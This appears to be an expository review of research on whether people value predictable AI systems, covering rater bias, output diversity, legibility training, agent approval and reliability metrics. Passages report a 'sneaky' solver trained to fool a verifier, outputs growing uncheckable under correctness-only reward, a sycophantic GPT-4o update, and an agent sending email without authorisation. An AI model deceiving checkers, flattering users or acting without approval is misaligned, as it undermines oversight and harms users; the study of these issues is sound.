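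Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to errors that a human would be unlikely to make. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot for parenting questions, had given a useless answer. Some errors were understandable, such as explaining where in the car to install a car seat when a parent had asked which one to buy. Others were stranger, such as answering the same question by recommending a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

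Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles. Of those who had seen the understandable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use it.

This is one of the few results in which people's actions, and not only their ratings, favour an AI system whose errors are easier to understand. Some of these people probably lost a good source of advice, because parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But they didn't knowingly accept worse advice in return for predictability. The strange errors lowered their estimate of the chatbot's performance 80% more than the understandable errors did. They took a strange error as a sign of low ability, which would make sense with a human adviser but was misleading here. That fits the explanation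 that people value predictability as a proxy for skill.

### Putting predictability before performance

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses six imaginary self-driving cars as part of its case for ranking predictability above performance. The cars succeed equally often but differ in how easily an owner can foresee their failures.

The paper defines unpredictability as the error that remains when each success or failure is forecast by the best predictor available within fixed limits on data, computing power and complexity. The same car can therefore be unpredictable to its owner and predictable to a program trained on data from thousands of trips.

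Because all six cars have the same average success rate of 62.5%, the example shows only that predictability should break ties. A case for putting it first has to include the cost of failure. Suppose a successful trip is worth 1 and a failed one costs c. The owner of a perfectly predictable car refuses every trip that would fail, so the car is worth 0.625 per planned trip. An unpredictable car that succeeds with probability p is worth p − (1 − p) × c, and it matches the predictable car when

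p = (0.625 + c) ÷ (1 + c)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the unpredictable car has to succeed on about 81% of trips to be as good as the predictable one. If a failure does ten times as much harm, it has to succeed on about 97%. If failures do no harm, 62.5% is enough, and being able to predict them has no value. The argument is therefore convincing for aids whose mistakes do a lot of harm, as long as the user has an alternative or can do without.

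The paper also describes a practical test in which researchers used the language model GPT-3 to convert messy data into a standard format. They trained a small separate program to predict GPT-3's failures from features of each task. When they rejected every task with a predicted chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3 got 69.2% of the remaining tasks right, compared with 55.2% of all tasks.

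In this test, the program predicted failures so that the user didn't have to. Someone who wants predictable aids only to avoid failures should be just as happy with such a filter, even without knowing how it works. If they still preferred an aid whose failures they could predict themselves, they would have to want that ability for another reason, such as control.

People may also fail to use the information they have. According to the paper, a question's difficulty for humans is a good predictor of whether a language model will fail, but people don't make good use of it when they decide which answers to reject. This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, who found no relation between human difficulty and ChatGPT's errors. Both results could be right, because Dreyfuss and Raux used school mathematics, which covers a narrower range of difficulty than the paper's mix of tasks.

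### Predicting whether an AI will land safely

A predictable car benefits its owner only if they can tell which trips will fail. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this ability in *Human control redressed*, using a computer game in which the player has to land a spaceship between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, 119 students watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped half to three quarters of the way through, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback during the task. The researchers had selected recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

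Students who knew who was flying correctly predicted 61.6% of the AI's successes and 54.2% of its failures, compared with 69.8% and 65.9% for the human. The gap was similar for students who didn't know who was flying, so it probably came from the way the AI flew. People usually tried to steady the ship above the landing area and then descend. The AI tended to leave the area between the flags and then slide back along the ground.

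Overall, the students judged roughly 59% of the AI's landings correctly. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, they could have done slightly better by answering "success" every time.

The students didn't generally overrate their predictions. When Kandul and colleagues asked how many guesses they had got right, their average estimate for the AI was close to the truth. But they thought they had done about equally well with the human, so they didn't notice that the AI was harder to predict. Only the better players were overconfident. Students whose own practice landings succeeded 10 percentage points more often estimated their accuracy about 2 points higher, but predicted no better.

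In the example with the two aids, a user who recognises 54.2% of aid B's errors is above the 42% needed to make B the better choice. But if they are as bad at recognising success as the students were, they will also override 38.4% of B's correct answers. The team would then be right only 86.4% of the time, which is worse than accepting everything B recommends (88%) and much worse than using A (92%). Someone who chose B because they felt able to spot its errors would lose performance by mistake rather than knowingly accept the loss.

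However, the students had little chance to learn. Marvin's players saw the result after every object and could work out when to trust it, whereas the students relied on first impressions of an unfamiliar flying style. With feedback, they might have learned that an AI ship outside the flags isn't necessarily in trouble. Kandul and colleagues also didn't ask which pilot the students would have preferred to supervise. The experiment does show that feeling able to predict an AI gives little protection by itself, a problem that also affects questionnaires about predictability.

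### Constant and varying errors

A person who supervises an industrial machine often has to correct it while it runs, and can't simply reject a bad result. Constant errors are then easier to deal with than varying ones. Statisticians split a machine's average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The operator can remove a constant error by adjusting the settings, but not random variation. A pump that always delivers 5 litres too much has an average squared error of 25. One that is right on average but typically strays by 2 litres in either direction has an average squared error of 4. Setting the first pump 5 litres lower reduces its error to 0, while the second pump's stays at 4. An operator who can make this adjustment loses no accuracy by preferring the first pump, like the investors who could correct a manager's consistently low forecasts.

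Operators don't judge machines only by their results so far. In simulated plants, even small errors that don't affect performance can greatly reduce operators' trust, though further increases in the size of an error matter less and less. Losing trust over a harmless error is reasonable if operators take it as a warning of worse to come, and we would expect this reaction if people value predictability as a sign of safety or skill.

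*Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray's influential account of how operators come to trust machines, reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated process plant. The results suggested that trust rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and only later on its predictability. If so, short experiments might underestimate how much predictability matters to people who know a machine well. But the proposed order is uncertain, because when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates and a simulated pasteurisation plant in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

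People can also have good reasons to prefer the more variable method. Suppose one forecasting method is always 5% off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no way to tell which. Another is almost exactly right half the time and 12% off the other half, so its average error is about 6%. Someone who gets a prize only for a near-perfect forecast should choose the second method, even though it is less accurate on average and less predictable. Even without a prize, someone might accept the extra risk because they value an exact answer much more than a fairly good one.

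Such a person evidently doesn't want predictable outcomes above all else. They might still want to know how the method works and what it will do next, and they would presumably welcome a warning about which forecasts would be 12% off.

### Choosing between AI and human judgment

If predictability strongly influenced people's choices, they might avoid even a more capable AI when they found it harder to anticipate than a human. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a press release about the analysis, people tended to prefer AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the task didn't require attention to them as individuals. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer humans.

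Patients often prefer a human doctor to an AI system that is better at identifying skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions require understanding their particular circumstances. People are more willing to use AI to forecast sales. The patients may be giving up accuracy to get personal attention, and the analysis provides no evidence that they are doing so for predictability.

Neither of the two conditions is about predictability, so the analysis neither directly supports nor rules out the idea that people value it over competence. The studies compared AI with humans, not a predictable AI system with a more capable one. MIT Sloan explains elsewhere that coders, not participants, rated perceived capability in each situation. People also tend to see consistency as a sign of skill, so a predictable AI system may seem more capable.

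People may want personal attention partly because they expect AI to make certain mistakes. A patient with an unusual medical history may expect an algorithm to overlook it and a doctor to ask about it. That patient would choose the doctor to avoid this mistake, and might change their mind if the algorithm asked the same questions.

The analysis also found that people were more favourable to AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. Someone may say they would trust an algorithm and still turn to a person when they have to decide, so attitude surveys probably overstate how far perceived capability leads people to use AI.

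## Ratings and use of language models

Preference labels change how a language model behaves, unlike participants' opinions of the agents in the experiments described so far. A slight preference among raters for the expected answer can therefore affect everyone who uses the model.

### From labels to behaviour

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and go on to preference training, which uses preference labels. The usual formula for these labels assumes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward:

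P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's reward is one unit higher, A wins 73% of the time. Developers estimate the rewards from many labels and train the model to give high-reward answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the base model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a bias to this picture. They suppose that raters reward an answer partly for being typical, which they measure by how probable the base model finds it:

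reward = usefulness + w × log(probability under the base model)

Here w is the strength of the bias. If k is the strength of the penalty for straying, the model that does best in training gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model)^(1 + w/k) × exp(usefulness ÷ k)

When several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them, so any positive w shifts the model towards the answer that was already most common. Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If w equals k, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 66%. If w is five times k, its share rises to 95%. The bias therefore matters most for requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories.

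### The size of the bias

To estimate w, Zhang, Yu and their co-workers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. Then they checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

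Raters favored more typical answers. The estimate of w was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, so raters did not sacrifice correctness by favouring the typical one. The researchers matched the pairs only on correctness, however, and a typical answer could also be clearer, better organised or more complete. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a sound judgement of quality.

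A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* used five base models and four datasets of preference labels. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs. Only two of the datasets rely entirely on human judgement, because GPT-4 produced the labels in one and another combined labels from different sources.

The estimate also fits the theory less well than it seems to, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the researchers measured the average per token (a word or part of a word). For answers of n tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + w/(n × k). If the three jokes are each 20 tokens long and k is 0.1, a w of 0.57 gives an exponent of 1.29, and the first joke's share rises from 50% to only 55%. To reach 95%, k would have to be about 0.006. A bias of the measured size would therefore narrow a model's answers somewhat, but the model would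 tell a single joke every time only if the penalty were very weak or there were some other cause.

Some models give almost the same answer every time. In the paper's example, a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee answered each time that the coffee had filed a police report because it got mugged. The paper proposes verbalized sampling, which means asking for five jokes together with their probabilities. Across poems, stories and jokes, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. People also rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 when the model was asked for one joke at a time, 2.93 when it was simply asked for five, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling.

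So the model can still produce other jokes. That doesn't show that raters caused the narrowing, because the remedy could work just as well if something else had caused it.

### Other causes of narrow answers

Preference labels can't explain a loss of variety that occurs before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) looks for the loss in Olmo 3, a set of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Each copy answered the same prompts 16 times, and the paper measures how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

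| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons at length before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of the Think version's loss occurred while it was imitating examples from just two other models. Preference training accounted for a larger share of the Instruct version's loss. Even there, human raters can't have directly caused much of it, because the preference pairs came largely from comparisons between models and from GPT's judgements. People's tastes could still have had an indirect influence, since developers had trained some of those models on human ratings.

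Part of the narrowing is improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers to a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss in diversity remained. The rest of the lost diversity had been among wrong answers. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of their diversity, but a model acting as judge chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. An agent can therefore become more predictable by becoming more competent, and people who welcome the change may not care about predictability.

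Two other papers from 2026 also complicate the account. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* accepts the finding about typicality bias but reports that some models' outputs vary too much on some datasets. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when prompts called for an even spread of choices, models gave the same option in more than 94% of attempts. It attributes this to instruction tuning.

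Language models now produce many labels, and their preferences may differ from people's. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses earlier data in which language models preferred model-written text when a person would not. It finds no sign that a model favours its own writing over that of other models, so models appear to share this preference.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training gives models this kind of taste. They followed two families of small models through training. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family. Measured by a base model from outside the family, the later stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% less in the other. Nearly all of this change occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The models' judgments hardly shifted towards predictable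 stories, though the data don't rule out a shift of up to about 5 percentage points between the stories that differed most.

A developer who relies on such judges may have a different problem, because after training the judges could no longer reliably pick a story over the same words in scrambled order when asked which was "more creative". One of them chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. They were much more reliable when asked which text was better.

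### Familiar text or a predictable agent

Raters' preference for typical text doesn't show that they prefer predictable agents. They read finished answers and weren't asked to predict them. They also judged one pair at a time, so they couldn't see whether a model would give the same answer again. A rater who chose the joke about the mugged coffee as the better of two didn't necessarily want to hear it repeatedly.

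Text that is probable under a language model can come from a chatbot that is hard to predict, and the reverse is also possible. A chatbot that answers every question in rhyming couplets is easy to anticipate after a day's use, but a base model would assign its answers very low probability. Another might write familiar, ordinary prose but be right or wrong without any pattern, which would make its success hard to predict.

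Zhang, Yu and their co-workers offer several psychological explanations for the bias. One is that people tend to like what they have met before, which would be a taste for familiarity itself. Another is that people tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better, which would make familiarity a proxy for quality, much as consistency can be a proxy for skill. HelpSteer can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would show raters a dozen answers from each of two models of equal quality, one more repetitive than the other, and ask which model they would rather use for a month.

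### Solutions that people can check

Training on preference labels may make answers more familiar, but a model rewarded only for correct results can become hard to understand. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling good solutions from bad ones.

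Kirchner and the other researchers call a solution legible if people can check it, which is different from being able to infer a robot's goal from its first movements. To keep solutions checkable, they trained three roles against one another:

- a small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct
- a "helpful" solver earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier
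- a "sneaky" solver earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced it

In each new round, the verifier also trained on the tricks from earlier rounds. By the end, people could check the helpful solver's work about as well as the original model's, and the solver solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

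The loss of accuracy is real, but it doesn't show how much accuracy people would give up for solutions they can check, because the researchers chose the trade-off and the checkers never had to pick a model. A customer who can't tell right solutions from wrong ones might also do better with the less accurate model, as with the decision aids whose errors users could recognise.

The method worked when training the verifier took between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the solver. A much smaller verifier led to weak solutions that were hard to check, and one as large as the solver led to strong solutions that were also hard to check.

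Kirchner and the other researchers suggested avoiding the tax by letting a model reason freely and then write a separate explanation for people. Reasoning models have since made a similar division common. The Think version of Olmo 3, for example, works through a problem before giving its final answer. When Karouzos and the other researchers suppressed that reasoning, scores fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers. The user gets a short, clear answer, but it may not show how the model reached it. MONA, which rewards steps an overseer can approve, deals with that problem more directly.

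### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Labels and laboratory tests record brief judgements, but an episode in August 2025 showed how people can react to losing a model they have used for months. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, from the menu. Users protested at once. By the next day chief executive Sam Altman had promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

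Altman wrote on X that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates its appeal among users who could select it, because most users had free accounts and couldn't.

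In the January announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for restoring the model. Some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to a new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Only the first reason has much to do with predictability. Someone who has spent a year learning which instructions produce a usable draft loses that knowledge when the model changes, like the players whose updated assistant began to make unfamiliar mistakes.

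GPT-5 also came with a router that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer, so users knew less about what they would get. The router failed for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Some early complaints may therefore have been about worse answers.

Warmth and attachment mattered to others. *MIT Technology Review* interviewed users who were grieving for GPT-4o that August, most of whom had thought of it as a romantic partner. Being able to predict GPT-5's replies more accurately would have done little to console them. OpenAI seems to have seen tone as a large part of the problem, since it made GPT-5 warmer about a week after its release.

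The people who missed GPT-4o in August were missing a model whose behaviour had already changed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users excessively, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

How long the preference for an old model lasts should help separate the explanations. A user who only needs to learn the new model's habits should stop minding the change after a few weeks, while someone who misses the old model's warmth may go on missing it. Subscribers who still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 had been able to use GPT-5 for more than five months, which suggests that they wanted more than a familiar tool. But those who went back to GPT-4o in August 2025 may have barely used GPT-5, and so had little chance to learn its habits.

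Warmth and predictability can also be hard to tell apart. A person who turns to a chatbot for encouragement every evening wants the encouragement and wants to be able to count on it.

These subscribers chose GPT-4o over a model that OpenAI considered more capable, which is better evidence of a preference than a questionnaire. But it doesn't show that they gave up performance, since a model can be better at mathematics and worse at the conversation someone wants. Usage data can't settle this, because the tone, the skill, the router and the menu all changed on the same day, and people then decided for themselves which model to keep using. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to give randomly chosen users a model with the same tone and quality as GPT-4o but unfamiliar behavior, and see how many would pay to switch back.

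### Approval before an agent acts

Predictability may matter more when a system can act on a person's behalf. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email. All of them had used chatbots, but none had used a comparable agent. Afterwards, 14 rated it more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier.

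The students wanted the agent to ask before acting mainly when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. On a scale from 1 to 5, this preference averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, which were finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. The researchers had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet it got the lowest score. In that task the agent only reported which file was ready, and the student could still check it before handing anything in, whereas a sent email can't be taken back.

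Pochampally and colleagues say that the students regretted the agent acting without authorisation, not the quality of its work. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without asking, though one acknowledged telling it to send the message. But quality may have played some part, because the email task also got the lowest score for success, 3.70, while every other task scored 4.30 or more.

The students also rated how well they had understood what the agent would do before it did it, which is close to perceived predictability. The average was lowest for the email, at 3.20, but the differences between tasks weren't statistically reliable. The students' wish to approve the agent's actions varied far more between tasks. This suggests that they wanted a chance to stop the agent more than they wanted to know what it would do, though a study of 20 people could have missed a moderate difference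 in foresight.

Reactions to the schedule are weak evidence for the opposite. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them, even though the file was harmless and the schedule was useful. They may have disliked the surprise itself, or taken it as a sign that the agent might do something worse without telling them.

No student in the study gave up performance for predictability. Approval steps take time, but the students never had to decide how much time they were worth, and they compared the agent with chatbots in general, not with a slower and more predictable agent. They also did the tasks in the same order, using a version of OpenClaw that sent email without a preview. Fifteen students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. A preview followed by a confirmation button gives users both foresight and control,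 so a later experiment could test them separately. One group would see each action in advance without being able to stop it, while another could undo actions but would get no warning.

### Reliability apart from average success

Users may find an agent unpredictable because it is unpredictable, and an average success rate can hide this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures to go alongside it. One is outcome consistency, for which an agent attempts every task several times. If p is its success rate on a task, that task's score is

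(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance on every task and scores 0.04. They are equally competent, but a user can learn what to give the first agent and can only gamble with the second.

Rabanser and the other researchers use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed, which has two parts. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which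 answers to check. Both parts concern outcome predictability, and the agent makes the forecast rather than a person.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one involving web research and files and the other simulating airline customer service. Over that period, overall reliability improved less than accuracy, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Agents often failed at a task they had solved on another attempt, even at the setting that removes most deliberate randomness. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but vary the order. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also change the result.

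Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. These results describe the agents of mid-2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

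The measures partly depend on competence. The main score for predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91, while one that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76. Neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks it will fail, yet the more accurate agent scores higher on predictability.

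These results and the work on narrow answers show why it matters which kind of predictability people reward. A model can tell the same joke every time and still book the right flight on only three attempts out of five. Labels that favour typical text might encourage this repetition without reducing failures at tasks like booking, and those failures probably harm users more.

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But that category covered inaccurate answers and the work of checking them as well as inconsistency, so the study doesn't show that people would trade accuracy for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that consistency isn't always welcome, since someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time.

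### What developers say they are aiming for

Developers have to strike this balance for all their users at once. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists several advantages of firm rules besides predictability: people can see in advance what the rules require, violations are easier to spot, and it is harder to talk a model out of following them. Anthropic nevertheless relies mainly on Claude's judgement, because rules can't anticipate every situation. For now, it also asks Claude to keep a strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. Claude may therefore miss cases where an unusual action would have been better, which Anthropic accepts because nobody can yet verify well enough when a model's judgement deserves more freedom.

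OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more of the choice to the people who use the model. It sets some limits that nobody can override. Within those limits, developers and users can change many of the defaults, following an order of authority. For example, a user who wants surprising ideas instead of the default behaviour can ask for them.

Both companies explain in their documents that they value predictability because it helps with things such as oversight, planning and resistance to manipulation. They would have the same reasons to limit surprises even if users did not prefer predictable models.

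## The value of predictability in experiments without AI

To test whether people value foresight for its own sake, an experimenter has to make it useless for anything else. In the experiments with robots, games and language models, participants could nearly always use what they foresaw. Some older experiments with electric shocks and lotteries, in which many of the subjects were rats, come closer to removing any practical use for foresight.

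### Warnings before a shock

In a common design from the 1970s, a rat receives electric shocks that it can't prevent, but it can press a lever to have a signal precede each shock for a while. Rats tend to press the lever, even though the signal doesn't help them escape the shocks. Badia, Culbertson and Harsh (1973) found that rats chose signalled shocks even when these were longer or stronger than the unsignalled ones. Badia, Coker and Harsh (1973) found that rats also chose frequent shocks with a signal over less frequent shocks without one.

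The preference doesn't seem to be an artifact of the procedure. In the standard procedure, the lever can only switch the rat to the condition with the signal, so a rat that pressed it for some other reason would still appear to prefer the signal. A later study (abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club) added a second lever for switching back and found the same results.

A rat might want the signal so it can brace itself, which could make the shock hurt less. The psychologist Martin Seligman suggested instead that the signal matters because, if it precedes every shock, the rat can tell it is safe whenever there is no signal. On either account, predictability is a proxy for less pain or less fear. It would be a terminal value only if the rat found the information rewarding in itself.

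Seligman's idea helps explain why a rat would accept a worse shock. Suppose a shock comes every two minutes on average. If a five-second signal precedes each shock, the rat has reason to be afraid for 5 of every 120 seconds, or about 4% of the time. Without signals, it has reason to be afraid all the time. If fear is unpleasant enough, avoiding most of it could be worth a longer shock.

If rats prefer signaled shock because they can brace for it, a very short signal should be worth less to them, since bracing takes time. *Choice for Signaled over Unsignaled Shock as a Function of Signal Length* (Abbott and Badia, 1979) varied the signal from half a second to two seconds, and the rats came to prefer signaled shock at only some of these lengths. This result fits the bracing explanation but doesn't rule out the safety explanation, because a signal too short for the rat to notice can't mark off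 the safe periods either.

An experiment in a two-compartment cage separated the effects of warnings and safety signals more directly. Rats avoided a compartment that had neither a warning before shocks nor a signal for safe periods. But when both compartments had the safety signal, the rats preferred the one without the warning. If they had valued information for its own sake, they should have welcomed the warning, or at least not avoided it. They apparently wanted to know when they were safe, and the warning was of no further use once they had the safety signal.

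A learned liking for safety signals can outlast the danger. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, rats could prevent shocks by pressing either of two levers, but only one lever also produced a signal they had learned to associate with safety. They pressed that lever more, even in a later test without shocks. The rats had learned to like the signal because it meant safety, but someone who saw only the shock-free test might think they liked it for itself. A preference for predictable robots could likewise persist after all danger is gone.

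Warnings don't always affect rats' choices either. When rats chose between one food pellet and two pellets followed by a delayed shock, stronger shocks made them less likely to choose the two pellets, but a signal before the shock had no consistent effect on their choice.

### Paying for useless news

Lotteries allow a cleaner test with people, because nobody has to prepare for the result or avoid it. In the first experiment in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, 40 participants had an even chance of winning 20 Australian cents in each round. While they waited 18 seconds for the result, they watched five cards turn over. They could choose informative cards, where mostly black meant a win and mostly red meant a loss, or similar-looking cards that revealed nothing. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only if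 the participant won. Participants knew that their choice of cards couldn't affect the result.

Participants chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds. They chose them well over half the time when the cards were free and less often as the price rose, though some still paid 5 cents. On average, they gave up 2.87% of their available winnings, about a quarter of the 11.25% they would have given up by buying the information every time. Over 112 rounds with expected winnings of $11.20, they gave up roughly 32 cents to get information early for about an hour.

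This is a real sacrifice for foresight that participants couldn't use. Their interest stayed about the same across the seven blocks of the experiment, even as they gained experience with information that brought no benefit. In a second experiment with 40 other people, the cards turned over at different speeds. Participants gave up 2.75% of their winnings and were slightly keener on information that arrived faster.

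The researchers explain the choices as an aversion to prolonged uncertainty. A model with this aversion fitted the choices of 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment better than one in which people cared only about money. But they point out that the model works equally well if people enjoy information rather than dislike uncertainty. If uncertainty is unpleasant, one could argue that people are buying relief and that foresight is still a proxy. The distinction between a proxy and a terminal value is then thin, because the relief comes from the knowledge itself, not from anything it leads to.

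Boredom is another possible explanation, since informative cards are more interesting to watch. To keep participants attentive to both kinds of cards, the experimenters occasionally showed a white X in place of a card and charged participants $1 if they didn't press a key in time. Participants responded about equally well with both kinds, so they weren't ignoring the uninformative cards, but they may still have found them duller.

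People make other sacrifices for information too. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* lists experiments in which they gave up winnings, paid small sums, made a physical effort or endured pain for useless information. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery immediately. They wanted the information more when the expected prize was larger and when the two possible prizes were further apart. The information was just as useless in those trials, so their curiosity seems to have depended on how much they cared about the result rather than on a general wish to have fewer unknowns.

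Some of this curiosity may be a desire for good news rather than for certainty. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* distinguishes wanting to end uncertainty early from wanting observations that predict good outcomes. A person with only the second desire would open a letter that probably contained good news and leave a worrying one closed.

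Wanting to learn an outcome early can even lead people to choose less predictable outcomes. According to *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*, people take more risk when they can get useless information about the result. Someone who chooses a riskier lottery because its drawing is more informative evidently likes finding out the result and doesn't mind the initial uncertainty.

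### Predictable partners and wrongdoers

People also appear to judge one another by predictability. In *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2020), participants read about dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. In one version, this meant pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley. Participants rated a character who made the sacrifice as less predictable and less moral than one who did nothing and let five people come to harm.

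*Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that the research grew to six studies with 1,988 US residents and 81 Dani, members of a traditional society in Papua. The Dani version of the dilemma used a falling tree instead of a trolley. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021), the results held after the researchers accounted for people's tendency to favour those who resemble them and for how typical each choice seemed.

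When the researchers made the characters who sacrificed one person seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred those who did nothing. So predictability probably influenced the moral ratings, unless the new descriptions also made the characters seem more principled. The correlation between the ratings would be weak evidence on its own, since people may call someone unpredictable because they already dislike them.

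Participants gave up nothing in these studies, because they rated characters in a story and would never have to rely on any of them. Predictability would have been useful if they had imagined relying on one. Turpin told Kara-Yakoubian that people may distrust someone who makes calculated sacrifices because some offer might be good enough to make that person break a deal or betray them. *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tests the related idea that people prefer social partners who treat acts such as killing as absolutely wrong. Someone with a firm rule against harming people is less likely to harm their partner when it becomes convenient.

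Turpin and colleagues see the preference as an adaptation that supports cooperation. This explains where the preference came from, but it doesn't show whether people now want predictability as a proxy for something else. People like sweet food for its own sake, for example, even if the taste for it evolved because sugar provides energy.

In *Better the Devil you Know Than the Devil you Don't*, the same group (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) studied how people judge someone who does something plainly wrong. Two early experiments, with 400 participants, compared two men who each break a stranger's jaw. Gerald punches his victim for no reason, while Richard does it to escape after robbing a bank of $50,000. Participants rated Richard as more predictable and more moral, even though he had also committed a robbery.

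This judgement could help people protect themselves. A bystander can stay safe from Richard by keeping out of his way, but has no obvious way to stay safe from Gerald. Gerald might also attack again tomorrow, while Richard has less reason to punch anyone when he isn't escaping. Participants may therefore have expected Gerald to do more harm in future and judged his character accordingly.

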